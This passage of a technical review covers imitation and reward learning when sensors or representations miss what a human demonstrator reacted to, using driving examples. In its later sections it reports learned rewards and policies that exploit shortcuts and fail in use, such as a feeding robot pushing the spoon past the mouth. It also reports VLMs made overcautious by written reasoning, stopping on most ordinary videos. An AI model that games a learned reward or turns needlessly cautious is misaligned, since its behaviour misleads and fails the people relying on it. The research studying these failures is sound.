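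Inverse reinforcement learning fails differently. It requires the outcome of each action, and if it learns these outcomes from the same footage, it will treat the driver as free to choose between driving fast on a clear road and driving more slowly behind another car. She seems to choose each half the time. The noisily rational model assigns equal returns to options that a person picks equally often, so the learner infers that she is indifferent between the two.

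### Three sets of sensors

Etesami and Geiger distinguish three views of the same road. Y_D is what the demonstrator perceives, Y_S is what the observer (here, the drone) records, and Y_T is what the learner's own sensors will detect when it drives. All three depend on the true state X.

The distinction matters because a self-driving car's cameras can usually see an indicator light, in which case the light is missing only from the footage. Etesami and Geiger show that if the learner's sensors match the demonstrator's, the learner's best policy is the demonstrator's own, which here means braking when the light is on. The car could follow this policy, but it has to work it out from footage that doesn't show the light.

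Whether it can do so depends on how the observer's sensor responds to each state, which Etesami and Geiger assume someone has measured. For every action a and outcome z, and for every reading yᵢ that the sensor can give,

P(z, a, yᵢ) = P(yᵢ | x₁) · P(z, a, x₁) + … + P(yᵢ | x_ℓ) · P(z, a, x_ℓ)

The left-hand side comes from the footage, and the first factor in each product comes from the sensor's specifications. The second factor is unknown. There is one equation for each possible reading and one unknown for each possible state.

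Suppose the drone carries a poor light detector that reports "on" for 80 percent of lit indicators and 10 percent of unlit ones. The driver brakes in half of all encounters, and the footage splits these into 0.40 with the reading "on" and 0.10 with the reading "off". Let p be the share of encounters in which she brakes and the light is really on, and q the share in which she brakes and it is really off. Then

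0.8p + 0.1q = 0.40
0.2p + 0.9q = 0.10

The only solution is p = 0.5 and q = 0. The learner can therefore infer that she brakes only for a lit indicator, even though the detector misses one in five.

Without the detector, the drone gives the same reading in every encounter, so we can only infer that p + q = 0.5. Infinitely many answers satisfy this equation, ranging from a driver who brakes only when the light is on to one who brakes only when it is off. More than one answer fits whenever there are fewer readings than states. Etesami and Geiger's algorithm then returns the corner points of the set of possible answers, and every mixture of these points fits the footage equally well.

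When a detector is barely better than chance, say right 55 percent of the time, the equations still have a single solution, but an error of 0.01 in how the footage splits between the two readings moves p from 0.50 to 0.40. The learner then needs a lot of data, as with the faint feature in the last section.

When the equations have more than one solution, the learner needs outside knowledge to choose among them. Etesami and Geiger supplied it in their simulation of the scene by adding a condition that in effect specified which way drivers respond to the light. They also tested on drone recordings from German motorways, but left out the indicators because they had no record of when the lights were on. Instead, they distorted other variables, such as distances and speeds. The exact method gave more erratic results than a simple averaging method, but was more accurate once it had enough data.

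### When the learner will never see the light

If the learner's own sensors also miss the light, solving the equations doesn't help, because the learner could not carry out the driver's policy even if it knew it. A different policy that the learner can carry out may still do equally well. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows when such a policy exists.

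In this version of the example, the right action depends on the combination of the position of the car in front and its tail light. The driver sees both and earns a reward of 1 every time. The footage shows only the position, so her choices look random. A program that exactly matches how often she takes each action in every recorded situation therefore earns 0.5 on average.

Zhang and colleagues test whether imitation is possible using a causal diagram, a drawing of the variables, including hidden ones, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. They erase the arrows that leave the driver's action, so that the action no longer affects anything. They then choose some recorded variables for the learner to use and check whether the action would still give any information about the reward once those variables are known. If not, the learner can copy how often the driver takes each action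 given those variables, and it will earn exactly what she earned. If some connection remains for every choice of variables, imitation fails in at least one world consistent with the diagram. They prove that this criterion is necessary and sufficient for a single decision.

The tail light fails the test because it affects both the driver's action and her reward. A hidden variable that affects only one of them does no harm. Suppose the driver goes a little faster whenever a certain song comes on the radio. The learner can't hear the song, but it can go a little faster equally often and get the same reward on average. Black ice that the driver doesn't notice also passes the test, since it affects her reward but not her action. The condition in *RAIL* is stricter and would rule out the song, because it doesn't allow the driver's action to depend on anything hidden.

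The criterion also identifies which recorded variables to leave out. In one test, Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car on the left, which depended on the tail light and the weather. The weather also affected the reward. A program that ignored the left-hand car reproduced the driver's distribution of rewards almost perfectly (a distance of 0.002, where 0 is identical), but the distance rose to 0.29 when the program included that car. A program that uses the left-hand car's braking ends up reacting to the weather, which the driver had not done.

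Sometimes the recordings allow imitation even though the diagram alone does not. Zhang and colleagues look for a recorded variable through which everything relevant affects the reward. If the reward depends only on the gap between two cars, and the footage shows that gap, the learner can look for a policy that produces the same distribution of gaps as the driver did. To do this, it must be able to predict from the data what gaps a new policy would produce. The method doesn't work in the indicator example, because no policy that ignores the light reproduces the driver's distribution of gaps. A car that sometimes accelerates will sometimes leave no gap, and one that always brakes will stay behind where the driver would have passed.

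### The horn that the car cannot hear

A learner can sometimes match a driver without sensing everything the driver reacted to. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) considers a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner without a microphone. In its example, conditions in front, behind and to the side together determine whether somebody honks. A learner with cameras in all three directions can infer whether somebody honked and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, no policy scores more than 0.5, while the driver scores 1. A designer who finds that drivers react to horns could therefore add a microphone or check whether the cameras already cover the situations that make people honk.

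Kumor and colleagues also extend the criterion from one decision to a sequence. They find that a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier one that the learner had to guess. Suppose the driver picks a lane because of a traffic report on the radio. The learner has to guess the lane without the report, but if it can see the queue a minute later and still move over, its first guess may not matter. The variables used to choose the later action then have to allow for the earlier mistake. Checking each decision separately would wrongly suggest that imitation is impossible.

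The losses in these examples are large because the examples are worst cases, in which hidden facts and actions combine so that missing one fact leaves the learner no better than chance. Kumor and colleagues also drew 10,000 random worlds for each of four causal diagrams. In the diagrams where using every available variable was a mistake, or where no choice of variables was right, the learner's average reward differed from the driver's by only 0.13 to 0.26 percent. Sampling error alone accounted for about 0.04 percent. So missing a randomly chosen variable changes the average reward very little. But indicators and horns are much closer to the worst case, because they exist to make one driver's action depend on another's.

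How much a hidden fact matters can also change from one moment to the next. In an example from *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023), the recordings omit the speed limit. This is serious on an open road, because the learner averages over speeds that were right for different limits and may take a winding road too fast. In heavy traffic the limit doesn't affect the driver's speed, so the learner can still match her. Knowing when a hidden fact doesn't matter makes some imitation problems solvable that would otherwise fail the test. But Jamshidi and colleagues prove that deciding whether imitation is possible then becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large diagram. Without such knowledge, one quick check of the diagram is enough.

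All of these results need a causal diagram, which Kumor and colleagues call a fundamental requirement for any agent that faces hidden variables. An engineer can probably draw a reasonable one for a motorway, but she can include indicators only if she knows that drivers react to them. The method lets her work out the consequences of something she already suspects the sensors miss, but it won't find an omission she hasn't thought of.

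### What earlier behaviour reveals

Some facts that the sensors miss stay true long enough to be inferred from the driver's behavior. A driver who knows that the road is slippery brakes early at every junction, so by the third junction a learner could guess from the recording that the road is slippery. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, train a model to make this kind of inference about what the expert knew and then use the result for imitation.

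Relying on past actions can mislead the learner, however. In the demonstrations, early braking is evidence of a slippery road because the driver braked for that reason, but the learner's own early braking is not. A program that has only learned to predict the next action from the previous ones treats both the same way, so one chance touch of the brakes can lead to a long stretch of overcautious driving.

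*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) adds disturbances that neither the expert nor the learner knows about. In one of its examples, airline pricing, the experts who set profit margins know about seasons and events that are missing from the data, but they don't know about fluctuations in operating costs that also affect the final prices. A learner should try to infer the seasons and events and ignore the cost fluctuations, but both look like unexplained variation in the price.

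A crosswind is a similar case on the road. The recorded movement of the car at time t is what the driver intended plus what the wind added:

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + ε_t

Here s_t is the recorded state, u_t is what only the driver knows, and ε_t is the wind, which averages zero. Let h_t be the recorded history up to time t. The best the learner can aim for is the driver's average intention given that history, π_h(h_t). Simply averaging the recorded actions gives something else:

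E[a_t | h_t] = π_h(h_t) + E[ε_t | h_t]

The last term is generally not zero, because a gust that began two seconds ago has already moved the car, so the recent history is correlated with it. Shao and colleagues' solution is to look at the history only up to k steps ago, before the present gust began. That older history contains no information about the gust, so given the older history the wind averages zero again, and the right rule has to satisfy

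E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

Economists call a variable used this way an instrument. The method requires the disturbance to add to the action and to die away within k steps. If k is large, the old history has little connection with the present, so the estimate is weak. Even with the right rule, the learner can only average over what the driver may have known, so some gap usually remains. The past is of little use for the indicator light, which comes on moments before the driver brakes. The learner can't predict the light from earlier footage unless there is a visible cue, such as a slow lorry that the other car is about to reach.

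### From copying actions to inferring a reward

Most of this work is about copying the demonstrator's actions. IRL researchers have also long dealt with incomplete recordings, but usually with an easier kind, where the camera loses sight of the demonstrator for a while. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes two remedies: the learner can count features only over the moments it observed, or it can treat the missing moments as unknowns and estimate them along with the reward. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) makes the second remedy more accurate and faster. It tests the method on a robot that learns to sort onions using a camera. Other workers sometimes block the camera's view, and it can't always distinguish a blemished onion from a good one. In such cases the learner's model already has variables for the missing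 information, because every onion has a position and a condition even while it is out of sight. If the model has no variable for an indicator light, the learner can't estimate whether the light was on.

*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies the harder case. In its example, a driver reacts to a horn that the drone did not record. She always responds correctly, so she earns the maximum reward of 1 whatever the recorded traffic and whichever action she takes. Averaged over what the footage leaves out, the reward is therefore the same for braking as for accelerating. IRL then infers a flat reward, under which every policy is equally good, as if the driver had no preferences. The policy it produces earns 0.5.

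Much of the theory of copying carries over. The learner can use the causal diagram to choose a safe set of recorded variables, then run an ordinary IRL method on those variables alone. Ruan and colleagues do this with two existing methods, one of them a later method related to Abbeel and Ng's. If the learner also knows something about the form of the reward, the policy it finds is guaranteed to do at least as well as the driver's and can do better.

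IRL places a stricter requirement on the variables than copying does, because it has to predict how well other policies would do, not just reproduce what the driver did. Ruan and colleagues show that a variable which is harmless for copying can make this prediction impossible. They therefore require a minimal set, one that would no longer meet the criterion if any variable were removed.

The learned reward is the driver's reward averaged over everything hidden from the learner, given what the learner can see. If horns become more common, or indicators rarer, that average may change even though the driver's own reward has not. This weakens the main argument for learning a reward, which is that it should hold up better than a policy when conditions change.

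When no causal diagram is available, exact imitation is impossible without further assumptions, according to Shao and colleagues' summary of *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*. In that paper, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues look for policies that are robust to whatever the data leave undetermined.

### Larger tasks

Until recently, researchers tested these methods only on small problems. With the sequential criterion, the set of variables can grow with every step, which is unworkable for a robot that takes a thousand steps. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) assumes that hidden influences reach back only a few steps and work the same way at every moment. It then solves the problem once for a short window and slides the window along. The selected variables become the inputs to otherwise unchanged IRL-type methods, including IQ-Learn, which learns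 how good each action is in the long run and thereby implies a reward.

The tests use two simulated robots, one like an ant and one like a person, that must find their way through mazes. The expert sees everything, but in the ant task the learner can't see which way the robot's body is pointing and has only a compass that the wind disturbs. After training, the wind changes. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, with and without variable selection.

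| Task | Expert | IQ-Learn, selected variables | IQ-Learn, all variables | Copying, selected variables | Copying, all variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 84.3 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 58.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 19.1 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

In the ant mazes, the choice of variables makes a large difference to the results. In the large humanoid maze, even the expert nearly always fails, and the two versions of copying perform within each other's margin of error. Before the wind changed, the programs that used the compass did about as well as those that ignored it, and sometimes seemed to do better.

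These results are weaker evidence about sensor gaps than they may seem. The learners succeed mainly because they ignore a misleading instrument, and Tagor and colleagues gave them the causal diagram that identified it. The missing orientation mattered little, presumably because the robot's position and joint angles contain most of the same information. It would be a harder test to hide something that the robot's other measurements don't reveal.

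### Restricting the expert

The other approach is to change the demonstrations so that the demonstrator reacts only to what the learner can see. In the last section's corridor example, the best behaviour was not the best one to demonstrate. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on a full driving task in the CARLA simulator.

Researchers who use the CARLA driving simulator often train a driving program in two stages. First they write an expert that reads the exact position and speed of every object from the simulator. Then they train a student, which has only cameras and other realistic sensors, to copy the expert. Students stopped improving well below their experts' level, even though researchers had spent years making the experts as good as possible on the assumption that better experts would produce better students.

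Nguyen and colleagues identified two ways the expert's knowledge of the traffic made it hard to copy. The expert reacted to things the student could not see, such as braking for a pedestrian hidden behind another vehicle. It also knew every speed and acceleration exactly, so it could pass other cars with tiny margins that were safe for the expert but dangerous for a student that had to estimate speeds from images.

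The new expert's rules are designed to match what the student can sense. It ignores pedestrians and vehicles outside the student's camera view, with allowances for their size, the weather and the time of day, and responds only to traffic lights that the camera can see. The student gets no direct information about speed limits and sees signs only occasionally, so the expert drives no faster than the limit or the typical speed of nearby traffic, whichever is lower. It brakes when a visible hazard is close, even if an exact calculation shows no collision. It slows down at night and in heavy rain, and when it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the other cars as larger than they are.

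Nguyen and colleagues then trained the same student model on the same amount of data from each expert. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about two kilometres, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres.

| Driver | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
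| Student of the original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Student of the restricted expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Original expert | 73 | 97.0 |
| Restricted expert | 73 | 96.8 |

On the long routes, the student's score rose by half. The gain on the short routes was small, probably because a route of 150 metres leaves little room for mistakes to add up. The restricted expert scored as well as the original, so the student's improvement did not come from a teacher with a higher score. On the long routes, the restricted expert completed 93 percent of the distance, compared with the original's 100, and must have made up for this with fewer infractions.

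Nguyen and colleagues changed what the expert could see and how cautiously it drove at the same time, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding things from the expert. A student that copies a more cautious driver may well have fewer accidents even if its sensors miss nothing.

The third mismatch was that the expert knew the whole route, while the student received only the next point to head for. Nguyen and colleagues changed how the student's network handles this point, and then also gave it the previous and following points. The two changes raised the scores to 42.1 and 89.3, and most of the gain on the long routes came from the first change. Adding sensors also helped. In a later version with more training data, a student with only cameras scored 43 on the long routes, and one that also had radar and laser sensors scored 54.

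The best student, which also had a larger network, scored only 62, while the expert scored 73. In a town not seen in training, the newer student scored 3.5 and the original expert scored 36.3. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to errors that build up when a student only copies the expert, which better-matched demonstrations don't prevent. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still lists the mismatch between learner and expert among the field's open problems.

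### Whether a person could drive this way

The expert in *LEAD* is a set of hand-written rules, and the student copies its actions without inferring a reward. Nguyen and colleagues say it remains open whether the same principles apply to human demonstrations. An engineer can easily remove a hidden pedestrian from a program's input, but a driver who has noticed a child behind a van can't choose to forget that the child is there.

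Some of the changes would be easy to ask of a driver. Driving instructors already teach people to slow down in heavy rain and to leave more room when turning across traffic. Restricting what she sees takes equipment, such as a remote station that shows her only the car's own camera images, so that she cannot react to anything the car failed to record. That would be reasonable in a simulator, but on a public road it would make her a worse driver, because she could not hear a horn or glance over her shoulder when she most needed to. It would often be simpler to let her drive normally and record more, by putting a microphone in the car or a camera at her eye level.

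An easier option is to let her drive normally and discard the stretches where she reacted to something the car could not detect. She would have to point these out herself, since on the recording they look like braking for no reason. Discarding them would also leave less data from the dangerous situations where the learner most needs examples. The remaining data could be misleading too, because if every drive in which she saw a child hidden from the sensors were removed, only the drives past empty gaps between vans would be left.

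A learner that infers a reward from restricted demonstrations also has to account for the demonstrator's limited view. A driver who can't see behind parked vans slows down for all of them, whether or not a child is there. That is the right behaviour for a car with the same limited view. But a learner that assumes she can see behind the vans will conclude that she dislikes driving fast past them. This mistake does little harm as long as the car keeps the same sensors and the streets stay much the same. If the car later gets a sensor that can detect people behind vans, it will still slow down when no one is there, because its learned reward penalises driving fast past vans rather than endangering children.

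None of this would help in the first example, where a ball rolled into the road. The car's camera filmed the ball, so a driver who saw only the camera's images would still see it, think of a child, and brake.

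## When the sensors record enough but the learner lacks the concept

### The case for learning from pixels

If the camera filmed the ball, the film may well contain everything the driver's judgement depended on, and a large neural network could presumably infer from the pixels what she inferred by looking. On this view, designers should stop choosing features, give the network the whole film, and let it find a reward that explains her driving.

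But the film also records much that is irrelevant to the driver's braking. Suppose the learner has ten scenes, the driver braked in about half of them, and the network can compute a million yes-or-no properties of an image, such as whether there is a ball or whether a shadow crosses the left lane. A property that is unrelated to her braking and true half the time still has a 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of matching it in all ten scenes. On average, nearly a thousand irrelevant properties would therefore match her braking perfectly. With thirty scenes the expected number falls to about 0.001, so more data quickly eliminates coincidental matches.

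Adding more scenes doesn't rule out properties that accompany the ball for a reason. Balls roll out on residential streets, where vans are parked. If vans appear in every scene with a ball and in no others, a reward that penalises speed near vans fits as well as one that penalises endangering children, whether there are thirty scenes or thirty thousand. The two rewards favour different behaviour on a quiet street lined with vans, or in a park with a ball and no vans. The school and the speed-limit sign posed the same problem, but both were on a list of features that a designer could check, and no such list exists for pixels.

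More varied recordings would help, but Bobu and colleagues note that this can take thousands of demonstrations per task.

### What each kind of representation leaves out

The main alternatives to raw input are hand-written features and embeddings. An embedding is a short list of numbers that a network learns to compute from an image. Some networks learn this from people's labels or comparisons, and others from a substitute task that involves no human judgement, such as reconstructing the image or predicting the next frame.

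| Representation | What it may leave out | What it may wrongly include |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written features | Anything the designer did not foresee, such as the ball | Features that don't matter for this task but correlate with ones that do |
| Raw input | Nothing that the sensors recorded | Everything else in the image |
| Embedding from a substitute task | Whatever the substitute task can do without | Whatever the substitute task needs, such as the texture of the road |
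| Embedding from human judgements | Whatever the judgements did not cover | Less, if the judgements are varied enough |

A ball takes up very few pixels, so a network trained only to reconstruct the image can blur it out with little increase in error. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, point out that substitute tasks merely change the designer's job from listing features to inventing tasks. They also warn that gaps in a very flexible representation can be hard to notice, because it allows some explanation for each of the person's actions even when no single explanation covers them all.

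Few researchers have measured how closely these representations match a human's. Bobu and colleagues collected three comparisons with raw input. In the first, a person taught the robot its features one at a time, which cut the error to a third of that with raw input, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. In the second, embeddings trained on both human task data and substitute tasks were up to 60 percent better aligned than raw input. In the third, embeddings made without human supervision did better than raw input if they happened to separate the relevant factors, and significantly worse if they didn't.

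### Measuring the match between two representations

Bobu and colleagues also propose a formula for how well the learner's representation φ_R matches the human's φ_H:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ_s ‖F φ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

The matrix F predicts each of the human's features as a weighted sum of the learner's features. The first term adds up the squared errors of these predictions over all situations s, using the best possible F. The second term lowers the score by λ for every feature the learner has. A perfect match would score just below 0, and worse matches have more negative scores.

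If the error is zero, then φ_H = F φ_R, and any weighted sum of the human's features is also a weighted sum of the learner's:

w · φ_H = w · (F φ_R) = (Fᵀw) · φ_R

The driver's true reward is then among the candidates. Each feature is penalised because it adds another chance for a spurious correlation. F has to be linear because an arbitrary function could recognise the ball from raw pixels, which would then have no error. Linearity is a proxy for "easy to learn from a few examples".

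A small test uses four scenes on the same street, with the same speed, lane and distance to the car ahead. In one, a dark ball lies on a pale, dry road, and in another, a pale ball lies on a dark, wet road. The other two scenes show the same two roads without a ball. The driver's representation is a single number, which is 1 if a child may run out (here, if there is a ball) and 0 otherwise. Let λ be 0.1.

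| Learner's features | Error of the best linear map | Number of features | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, lane, distance ahead | 1 | 3 | −1.3 |
| Brightness at the ball's spot, brightness beside it, a constant | 1 | 3 | −1.3 |
| Ball detector and five facts about parked vans | 0 | 6 | −0.6 |
| Ball detector | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |

Speed, lane and distance carry no information about the ball. The two brightness readings are enough to tell whether there is a ball, because they differ exactly when there is one. But no weighted sum of the readings is high when they differ and low when they agree. For both learners, the best map gives 0.5 in every scene, so the error is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The measure therefore gives the same score when the concept is absent as when it is present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. This understates how useful the brightness readings are, because a small network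 could learn the rule from these four scenes. The rule is much harder to learn with a real camera, where the ball can be any colour and appear anywhere in the picture.

The formula is more useful for thinking about the problem than for computing, because nobody can write down φ_H or add up errors over all situations. A designer could add up errors over only the recorded drives, but if every ball in those drives came with a van, a van detector would score as well as a ball detector. Unlike the teaching risk, the formula ignores how much each feature matters to the driver, but it can describe a learner with features that the human lacks.

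### More inputs and worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows that extra information can make a learner worse. In its example, a network learns to copy a driver from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driving very well, but on the road the network doesn't brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A network trained with the dashboard masked has to rely on the pedestrian in the image, and it drives well. Unlike in the case of the unrecorded indicator, the sensors here record the cause of braking, but they also record an effect that is easier for the network to use.

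De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input in several standard control tasks. In the Atari games, they printed it as a small symbol on the screen. They trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, with and without this addition. The networks that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the extra symbol predicted unseen expert moves better than the network without it, but played worse.

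They also reprinted another group's results from a near-photorealistic driving game. One network received an overhead view of the current scene, and the other also received the car's recent path.

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and recent path | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Scene only | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

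The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the pattern matches the controlled tests. The recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing the same thing.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then searched for the right subset, either by asking the expert about situations where versions of the network with different inputs switched off disagreed most, or by letting those versions act and scoring the results. Both approaches need information that the recordings don't contain. The method also assumes that the inputs are already separate factors, such as "brake light" and "pedestrian", rather than pixels.

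The problem persists despite several remedies. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists its forms, including driving programs that learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Researchers have disagreed about whether the cause is causal confusion or feedback from a program's own mistakes. Asking the expert again during training is a general but demanding remedy. The other fixes each address one form, and none has been shown to work on another. In current driving networks, the car's own speed and motion are a common shortcut. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes this to designs that mix the car's motion into the picture of the scene too early, and keeps the two apart until later. *CausalVAD* (2026) gives an example closer to the vans. If other cars brake mostly at intersections in the training data, a program may learn to slow down at intersections,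 even empty ones, and react slowly when a car brakes anywhere else.

### A reward that passes its tests and fails in use

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that learned rewards are vulnerable to such shortcuts, as copied policies are. Their learner received comparisons between pairs of trajectories instead of demonstrations, but it used the same noisily rational model as IRL. The researchers generated the comparisons from a known true reward so that they could check the result.

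The researchers made the conditions favorable by giving the learner more than 50,000 comparisons and every fact that the true reward depended on. They then trained a simulated robot arm on the learned reward and compared its success rate with that of an arm trained on the true reward.

| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
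|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, let d be the distance from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward is roughly −|d|, so it rises as the spoon gets closer to the mouth. Nearly all the recorded movements approached from the front, where −|d| and −d are equal, and the network learned something like −d. At d = −20 centimetres, the true reward is −20 and the learned one is +20, so the robot tried to move the spoon past the mouth. The network could have computed |d| from its input, but the training data did not require it to.

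In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the good policy scored 124. Under the true reward they scored −27 and 129, so poor optimisation did not cause the failure. In the reaching task, performance fell almost in a straight line as Tien and colleagues left more of the irrelevant joint angles and speeds in the input. Throughout, accuracy on unseen comparisons was a poor guide to how good the policy would be, and some rewards that were more than 99 percent accurate still produced bad policies.

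IRL has some protection against this kind of failure. In methods like Abbeel and Ng's, a policy that moved the spoon behind the head would fail to match the demonstrations, and the learner would revise the reward. Tien and colleagues likewise suggest asking for new comparisons as learning proceeds. But these checks can only catch failures that appear in the environment where the learner tests its policy. If that environment has vans wherever there are balls, a reward based on vans can reproduce the driver's behaviour there and fail only in another town, where balls appear without vans.

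*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem "reward confusion" and relates it to a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end. Programs trained on that game can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

### Using human judgements to shape the representation

The film doesn't show which of its contents matter, so several researchers have asked people which ones do. Earlier work used ready-made features or simple states such as positions. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to images in *What Matters to You?*, using a method called RAPL.

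The person ranks three videos of the task from best to worst. The best one, i, serves as the anchor, and training adjusts the embedding so that the second, j, lies closer to it than the third, k. With d as the distance between two embedded videos, the model is

P(j is closer to i than k is) = e^(−d(i,j)) / (e^(−d(i,j)) + e^(−d(i,k)))

If the distances are 1 and 3, for example, the probability is 88 percent. Training chooses the embedding that makes the person's rankings most probable. To compute the reward, an algorithm matches the frames of the robot's video to those of a preferred demonstration so that the total distance between them in the new embedding is as small as possible. A smaller total means a higher reward. This is feature matching, as in Abbeel and Ng, except that human judgements have shaped the features.

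The first tests used a simulated person and a simple world where a robot pushes objects to a goal. In one task the robot had to avoid a forbidden zone, and in the other it had to push the objects together. With 150 rankings, RAPL did as well as the true reward in the first task and better than two other methods in the second. One of these methods learned a reward directly from the same 150 rankings. The other used 500 demonstrations to learn to estimate progress on the task, and it gave high scores to behaviour that the simulated person disliked.

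Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) extended this work to real robot arms and human participants in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*. They learned a reward from only 20 human rankings and used it to generate many artificial rankings. With these they adjusted a robot's existing policy for tasks such as picking up a bag of crisps by its edges rather than its middle. This took a fifth of the human data that the usual approach needs, a useful reduction because collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day.

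However, a ranking doesn't record why a video is good or bad. A drive that endangers a child and one that scrapes a van might be equally bad, and RAPL could then give them almost the same embedding. Such similar embeddings may be good enough for the reward behind the rankings, but not for another reward that treats the two drives differently.

Later work has trained models at a larger scale. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) took a pretrained vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, and trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model learns to estimate how far a task has progressed and which of two recordings better completes an instruction. It was 32 percent better than earlier models at telling successful attempts from poor ones, and robots that learned with it succeeded at least twice as often as with the best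 alternative. But the comparisons come from automatic rules, such as ranking a successful attempt above a failed one, not from people's preferences. A robot that crushed the crisps while picking up the bag would presumably still get a high score. All these experiments used simple simulated worlds or robot arms, so they are only indirect evidence about driving.

### What pretrained models contain

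Pretraining weakens the argument against learning a reward from pixels. A model pretrained on a vast number of images and captions doesn't have to learn what a pedestrian is from fifty drives. But it may still lack the concept a driver relies on, or may not represent it in a form that a simple reward could use.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, measured something very close to the error term in the alignment formula. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one fact, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way the pedestrian was walking. They then trained linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's internal values, to recover that fact at every layer, and tested each probe in a town that was not in its training data.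 The vision-language models all had fewer than four billion parameters, because larger ones do not run on the computers in cars.

The presence of a pedestrian was easy to recover from the middle layers onwards in every model, but orientation was harder to recover, even in a model that its developers had tuned for driving. At best, orientation was implicit in where things were in the image, and in some cases no linear probe could find it. All the concepts faded quickly as the object's distance increased from 5 to 50 metres, a range that a car at 50 km/h covers in under four seconds.

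In some cases the probe found the fact but the model still gave the wrong answer when asked directly. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. In a perceptual failure, the fact isn't linearly available. After a cognitive failure, a reward built on the model's internal values could still use the fact, but one built on its verbal answers could not. However, "a pedestrian is present" is a much simpler concept than "a child may be about to step out", and the study did not probe for anything like the second.

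### What the models use

Even if a pretrained model represents the right concept, the learned reward may depend on a different one. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 numbers and the learner fits a weighted sum of them to 50 scenes. The scenes place at most 50 constraints on the 1,000 weights, so the weights can vary in at least 950 independent directions without changing the fit. Since the embedding represents both the child and the van, one set of weights may depend on the child and another on the van. Pretraining provides both features, but the learner still needs demonstrations that show which one the reward should use.

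Researchers have begun to test what driving programs use by removing things from the scene. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited SparseDrive, a published planner that learned by imitation. In 81 recorded frames, the researchers deleted each detected road user from the planner's internal list and measured how far the planned path moved. Road users that could physically affect the car had on average 9.5 times the influence of those that couldn't, so the planner was mostly responding to the right things. In individual frames, though, an irrelevant road user could move the path as much as a relevant one. Removing the suspect influences changed the usual accuracy score, the distance from the human driver's path, by less than 0.1 metres, so that score would not have revealed the problem.

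The audit also lacks the driver's concept. It measures relevance by geometry, mainly by whether an object or its predicted motion overlaps the car's path. A child standing still on the pavement would score close to zero, so the audit would classify caution about her as spurious.

Vision-language models did worse in a similar test. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five open models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. They then masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or a patch of background in footage from before the collision. People changed their decision mainly when the cause was masked. One typical model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, changed its decision in about 46 percent of cases whichever of the three was masked. Decisions this unstable could hide a small effect of masking the cause, but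 there is no sign of a large one.

Oh and Lee also trained versions that first had to write what would have prevented the accident. This made them more cautious but not more selective. On ordinary videos without accidents, the Qwen versions chose to stop or slow down 61 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 25 percent without the written reasoning.

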